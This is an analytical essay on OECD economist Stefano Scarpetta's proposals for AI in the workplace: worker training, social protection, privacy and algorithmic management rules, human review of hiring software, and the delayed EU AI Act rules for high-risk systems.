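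A few governments had begun to act by July 2023. In his OECD editorial, Scarpetta mentioned Ireland's investment in formal education and programmes in Germany, Finland and Spain to teach AI skills through vocational training and lifelong learning, but he called such efforts limited. He also cited OECD research that found workers fared better with AI when they had been trained to use it. The training may explain this result, or firms that train their staff may just be better run in other ways.

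On the education blog, Scarpetta gives priority to a skill he calls cognitive awareness, which means knowing how good you are at a task and how good your partner is, whether a colleague or an AI system. Workers need to know both to decide when to use AI. Generative AI can make them much more productive, he writes, but only on tasks it can do well.

An accounts clerk might use an AI system to read invoices and explain the tax rules on foreign purchases. She is good at matching invoices but knows little about foreign tax. The system copies amounts accurately but sometimes invents a tax rule. If she has cognitive awareness, she lets it copy the amounts, spots the occasional error herself, and takes the tax question to an adviser because neither she nor the system is reliable on it. Without that awareness, she may accept the invented rule because it is clearly written, or waste time typing in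 figures the system would have got right.

Scarpetta thinks that people misjudge AI because they judge it as they would a person. Someone who can write a fluent page on tax law has usually studied it, but an AI system can produce the same page without reliable information. Workers may also misjudge their own abilities. He cites an OECD finding that as many as one in four young people had poor reading comprehension yet believed they could easily understand difficult texts. The finding does not show how the same people would handle AI, but a person who misreads a difficult text is less likely to notice when a summary of it is wrong.

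A course in cognitive awareness would have to teach people to test an AI system on questions they can already answer, and to repeat the test when the software changes. It would be hard to teach the subject as a list of things AI can't do, because each new system would make part of the list out of date. Scarpetta does not go into this much detail.

In 2026 OECD staff added an economic reason for training. Lichtenberg quotes their finding in the June Economic Outlook that a "lack of workers with digital skills" was becoming a barrier to adopting AI. In the OECD's 2022 survey, about 40% of employers had already said that their workers' lack of the specific skills needed to work with AI was an obstacle. The 2026 finding is the staff's, although Scarpetta was one of five people who supervised the report. His signed editorial in the OECD (2026) volume deals mainly with energy prices and does not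 discuss AI skills.

The finding complicates his argument because, if missing skills are slowing adoption, training will speed it up, and employers may then automate tasks sooner. That would suit the OECD in one respect, since its staff estimate that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. A clerk is still better off with the skills, but a successful training programme could also increase the number of people who have to change jobs, and some of them will need an income while they do so.

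### Social protection

Scarpetta's proposals on social protection, such as unemployment benefits and income support, are much less developed than those on training. The most direct statement is a single sentence in the 2025 chapter, where Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta write that all workers at risk of automation will need adequate and timely support, along with access to social protection and retraining. They do not say how high benefits should be, how long they should last or who should pay for them. They do suggest that public employment services use AI to tailor their help to each jobseeker.

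The interviews add little. Scarpetta told the Journal of International Affairs that governments should combine skill, labour and social policies so that they reinforce each other, deal with the trade-offs, and target policies better. The OECD podcast's description refers to "the right policies and support".

The OECD has gone further than Scarpetta has. In another podcast, the OECD's *Retrofitting social security to new ways of working*, its head of social policy, Monika Queisser, discusses how to adapt pensions, unemployment benefits and medical insurance for temporary, part-time and self-employed workers, and considers a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Scarpetta presumably knew this work well, but her views on basic income are not necessarily his.

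The missing details matter because AI may harm people in ways that ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. The Carnegie Endowment argues that systems designed for stable, long-term jobs are poorly suited to the gradual erosion of work. Someone whose hours shrink from 38 to 25 as software takes over her tasks still has a job, so in many countries she would get little or nothing. A graduate who can't find a first job because firms have frozen hiring has usually paid no contributions, and so can't claim insurance benefits. The gap for graduates may be the more serious one, because Bonin and colleagues found that Danish firms adopting AI shrank by hiring less, not by laying people off, and hiring freezes were also common in the OECD's 2026 survey. Temporary and self-employed workers, who get less training, often have weaker insurance too.

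Scarpetta could have addressed how to share the gains from AI, which a policy of training and temporary support leaves largely to employers. In a draft resolution, Karamanli asks governments to provide strong social protection, retraining and help with moving between jobs. She also asks them to explore shorter working hours and encourage employee share ownership, so that workers receive part of the gains. The draft is no more specific than Scarpetta about benefit levels.

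Money is another difficulty. The Parliament Magazine reports that the EU's fund for displaced workers has just €35 million for 2026–27, and that national governments are responsible for most training and employment policy. If helping each person costs €5,000, the fund could help 7,000 people across the EU. That is fewer than the 9,000 who would lose their jobs in Germany every month if all the jobs in the German projection disappeared.

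In his June 2026 OECD editorial, Scarpetta advised governments to target energy relief more narrowly and give it an automatic end date, because high public debt and spending on ageing and defence left little room in their budgets. If he applied the same reasoning to AI, he would probably favour temporary help for identifiable groups of displaced workers over a universal payment. Such help would be cheaper, but officials would have to show that AI was the reason someone had no job, which is very hard to do for a graduate whom nobody hired.

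## The rules he wants for AI at work

If Scarpetta is right about employment, most people will keep working while AI changes how employers hire and supervise them. His proposals for them are much more detailed than his proposals on benefits. He starts from the view that employers should keep using AI. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta write that failing to invest in it would give up real chances to improve working conditions. In the OECD's 2022 survey, four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said it had made their work more enjoyable.

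He also thinks much of the necessary law already exists. In his September 2023 slides for Italy's culture ministry, Scarpetta listed data protection, intellectual property, anti-discrimination and workplace safety law as already applying to AI. In an OECD editorial that July, he wrote that employers in Germany, France and Italy need the agreement of workers' representatives before they monitor staff with digital technology, and that Italian courts had already applied anti-discrimination law to AI.

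TUAC (2023), the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, describes one such Italian case. Deliveroo used an algorithm to rank its riders by reliability and gave those ranked higher first choice of work slots. The union confederation CGIL had to sue, but ordinary discrimination law was enough to win the case. The court found indirect discrimination because the ranking did not account for lawful reasons for missing a shift, such as illness or a strike.

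Scarpetta expects that laws written without AI in mind will need adapting. His editorial lists four approaches that governments were considering: adapting workplace legislation, auditing and certifying AI systems, keeping a human in the loop, and explaining the logic of AI-powered decisions in terms people can understand. The 2025 chapter matches each risk with remedies.

### Work pace and privacy

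Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta warn that AI monitoring can raise the pace of work until people suffer stress or start ignoring safety rules. TUAC's response to the 2023 Outlook gives the OECD's survey results, with separate figures for workers managed by AI.

| Effect of AI reported by workers | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work, all respondents | 75% | 77% |
| Faster work, those managed by AI | 85% | 76% |
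| Less control over the order of tasks, all respondents | 20% | 20% |
| Less control over the order of tasks, those managed by AI | 23% | 31% |

AI management was associated with faster work in finance and less control in manufacturing. Only about one worker in 15 was managed by AI, which would be roughly 350 people across both sectors. With so few people, the three-point difference in control in finance could easily be due to chance, though the eleven-point difference in manufacturing probably isn't.

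TUAC objects that the surveys could only reach people who still worked at the firm after it adopted AI. OECD staff made a similar point about health, noting that workers harmed by AI may have been more likely to leave. The surveys therefore probably understate the harm somewhat.

Most OECD countries already require employers to assess and reduce risks at work. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta say this duty covers AI tools too, though mental health may need more attention. They suggest that governments encourage or require risk assessments, audits and certification, and strengthen labour inspectorates. They also say most countries lack comprehensive rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, assess or discipline workers. Their examples of existing rules include the American Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was only a bill when they wrote, and the EU's directive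 on platform work, which covers a small part of the workforce.

Algorithmic management is much more widespread than that. Salvi del Pero (2026), in the Athens presentation *The impact of AI on the labour market*, showed that between 76% and 81% of managers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain worked for firms that provided at least one such tool. The share was 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. These figures are compatible with the one in 15, because a firm can provide a tool that only some managers use, and many workers may not think of scheduling software as AI that manages them.

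On privacy, the chapter reports that 57% of workers were worried when their employer's use of AI involved collecting data. According to TUAC's account, this figure covers only workers who said their employer collected such data. The chapter's chart shows that 24% agreed strongly that they were worried and 32% agreed somewhat.

Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta want employers to collect workers' data only for legitimate purposes and to tell workers and their representatives what they collect and why. Workers, or unions on their behalf, should be able to correct or delete sensitive information or restrict its use. Limiting what employers may collect is better than relying on consent, because it protects even applicants who don't dare to object. As TUAC notes, OECD staff themselves doubted that anyone can give meaningful consent in a job interview, where refusing may mean not getting the job.

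### A rejected application

A hypothetical case illustrates the remaining risks. An accounts clerk who has lost her job applies for a post at an insurance company. The company receives 400 applications, and its screening software gives hers a low score. She gets a rejection the next morning.

A clerk who is turned down for a job first needs to know whether software was involved. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta write that some American states require employers to tell applicants or employees when they interact with AI, though often only in hiring or monitoring. Without such notice, the clerk will probably assume that a person read her application and preferred someone else.

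She then needs an explanation. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the chapter, people are often told only what the system optimises. The insurer might tell the clerk that its software ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform, which is accurate but doesn't help her.

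The chapter also mentions tools that change some of a system's inputs to show how the output changes. If removing a two-year gap from the clerk's employment history raised her score from 41 to 68, she would have something specific to contest, especially if she had spent those years caring for a parent. The test would not show whether the gap was a fair reason to reject her.

Human review is the next safeguard. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves the AI's decisions, from a human "on the loop", who monitors them. They warn that even where the law requires human involvement, reviewers may accept a recommendation without examining it because it is hard to understand or they have too much to check. A recruiter with three hours for 400 applications has 27 seconds for each. She will also find it easier to defend a decision that matches the software's score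 than one that doesn't.

An employer could reduce this problem by giving reviewers fewer cases and hiding the score until they have formed their own view. It could also record how often they overrule the software, since a reviewer who never does so in a thousand cases is probably not reviewing them. The chapter does not go into these details, but without such measures, reviewers could meet a legal requirement for human review by doing little more than signing off on the software's decisions.

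Even a good review of her own case wouldn't show the clerk how the software treats other people. Suppose 60 of the 300 applicants under 50 (20%) got an interview, compared with 8 of the 100 older applicants (8%). An auditor with all 400 results would notice the difference. It wouldn't prove discrimination, since the older applicants might have had less relevant experience, but the auditor would know to investigate it.

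Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta recommend impact assessments, plus regular audits after an employer starts using a system, because AI trained on biased or unrepresentative data can make existing discrimination more systematic. TUAC points out that AI-run recruitment tests can shut out disabled people. An auditor will struggle to detect this if the employer doesn't know which applicants are disabled.

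If the audit does find discrimination, the chapter says it is often unclear whether the developer, the seller or the employer should be held responsible, partly because AI systems can change as they learn from new data. The developer may say the software was fair when they delivered it, and the insurer may say it followed the instructions. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta want clear lines of responsibility and government guidelines for employers, but they don't say who should compensate the clerk.

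Some of these problems begin when developers build the software. On the OECD's education blog, Scarpetta reports that in most of the countries studied, fewer than 1% of vacancies for professionals who develop or adapt AI mentioned ethical, responsible or trustworthy AI. The share had risen sharply between 2019 and 2022, but he wanted companies to hire for these skills and train existing staff in them. Job advertisements are a rough guide to what developers do, though, since companies may test for bias without mentioning it in their vacancies, or mention responsible AI without doing any testing.

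### Whether consulting workers helps

Scarpetta also wants employers to discuss AI with workers before introducing it. He makes a causal claim in the heading of one of his 2023 slides, "Social dialogue contributes to better results", above charts comparing firms that consulted workers with firms that did not. In his editorial, he more cautiously describes only a pattern, that outcomes are better where firms discuss new technology with workers.

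The pattern comes from the OECD's 2022 surveys. Cazes (2023) reports in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*, a chapter of that year's Outlook, that the share of workers who credited AI with better health and safety was 9 percentage points higher where the company consulted its staff. According to the note to her chart, however, employers answered these questions. If so, the evidence is weaker, because a manager who wants to present the company well may say both that it consults staff and that AI has gone well.

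Differences in how well firms are run could also explain the whole gap. Suppose that 65% of firms that consult are well run, compared with 35% of firms that don't, and that AI improves safety in 70% of well-run firms and 40% of the rest, whether or not they consult. AI would then improve safety in 59.5% of the firms that consult and 50.5% of the others, a gap of exactly 9 points. Cazes says that the surveys cannot establish causality, and that being consulted may make people feel better about AI even if little has changed.

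She also analysed a 2019 European survey of 45,420 workplaces, taking account of their size, industry, country and economic situation. AI use was associated with a larger reduction in heavy lifting in workplaces that had a works council (by 3 points) or a health and safety representative (by 4 points). But she found signs that cause and effect might run the other way. And because she counted any workplace with interactive robots or wearable devices as using AI, the result is more relevant to factory robots than to software that screens applicants.

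Consultation probably still helps, since the people who do a job often know where new software will fail. The larger difficulty is that many workers have nobody to speak for them. Cazes reports that average trade union membership across the OECD fell from 33% of employees in 1985 to 16% in 2019, and that the share covered by collective agreements fell from 46% to 32%. Even in Germany, where representation is strong, a 2019 survey by the union ver.di found that almost two-thirds of workers' representative bodies had no part in planning AI projects, and a third did not know whether their employer used AI.

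Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta therefore want governments to help unions and employers' organisations represent more people, and they want workers' representatives to learn about AI. They note that employers could also use AI to track workers' contacts and stop them organising. Neither proposal would help the clerk much, who doesn't yet work for the insurer and may have no representative there.

### From principles to enforcement

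Unions and employers' bodies both welcomed the 2023 Outlook's call for rules, but for different reasons. In *OECD urges to prepare for AI revolution* (2023), the World Employment Confederation, the staffing industry's international body, backed action to enforce the principles of trustworthy AI. It also said the industry was already ahead, citing its own code on the ethical use of AI in recruitment. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, concluded that workers needed stronger unions and collective bargaining. It thought the OECD's optimistic tone weakened the case for urgent action, and that the OECD had paid too little attention to the psychological risks of constant surveillance and to employers' use of data against unions.

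An industry's own code may improve how its members behave, but a rejected applicant usually can't enforce it, or a set of general principles, in court. OECD countries adopted their AI Principles in 2019, but by 2022 few advertisements for AI developers mentioned ethics. Fewer than one in five AI ethics guidelines mention international labour standards, according to an International Labour Organization paper covered in Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026).

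Scarpetta raised much of this objection himself. In the editorial he reported experts' concern that governments' response to AI "still lacks specificity and enforceability", and he called for "concrete, actionable and enforceable implementation plans". He also wanted countries to cooperate so that differences between their rules would not harm innovation or start a race to the bottom. But he named no penalties and did not say which authority should enforce the rules. The closest he comes is the 2025 chapter's support for labour inspectorates.

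Some of his examples are now out of date. The editorial cited a Canadian bill that would have required explanations in plain language, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The chapter cited guidance that the US Department of Labor had written in response to a presidential order that Donald Trump revoked the same month. *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market*, a 2026 OECD review of the G7, the EU and some Latin American countries, found that governments still dealt with AI at work mostly through existing labour policies, and that measures on privacy, transparency and accountability were only emerging.

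The 2025 chapter also says that the OECD was preparing a recommendation on AI in the labour market. The OECD does not appear to have adopted one by autumn 2026. A September 2026 report on the OECD's AI work by PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, cites the OECD's general AI recommendation of 2019, amended in 2024, when discussing existing instruments. This is only weak evidence, because the passage does not claim to list every instrument.

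The general recommendation already covers work briefly. As UNI Global Union summarises it, governments should use social dialogue and training to ensure a fair transition, and should promote responsible AI that improves safety and job quality. A separate text could be more precise about screening software or monitoring. But OECD recommendations are not legally binding, so member countries would still have to pass and enforce their own laws.

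Unions have reason to worry that the OECD will be too vague. In early 2026 it published guidance to help companies identify and deal with harm from AI. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, complained in *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the guidance did not mention the risks AI poses to workers.

### The delayed EU rules

The EU AI Act comes closest to the enforceable rules Scarpetta asked for. Its high-risk category includes software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers, and for assigning them tasks. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta explain that developers must assess these systems before selling them, and employers must use them according to the instructions.

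These duties do not apply yet. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers can follow to show they comply. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

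The delay has critics on both sides. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely bought time. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that the amendment also took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record that would show why. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law.

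The European Parliament wanted to go further and in late 2025 asked the Commission for a separate law on AI and algorithmic management at work, according to *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026). If an insurer's recruitment software rejects a job applicant in December 2026, the applicant will have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, because the Act's rules on such software will not bind the insurer for another year.
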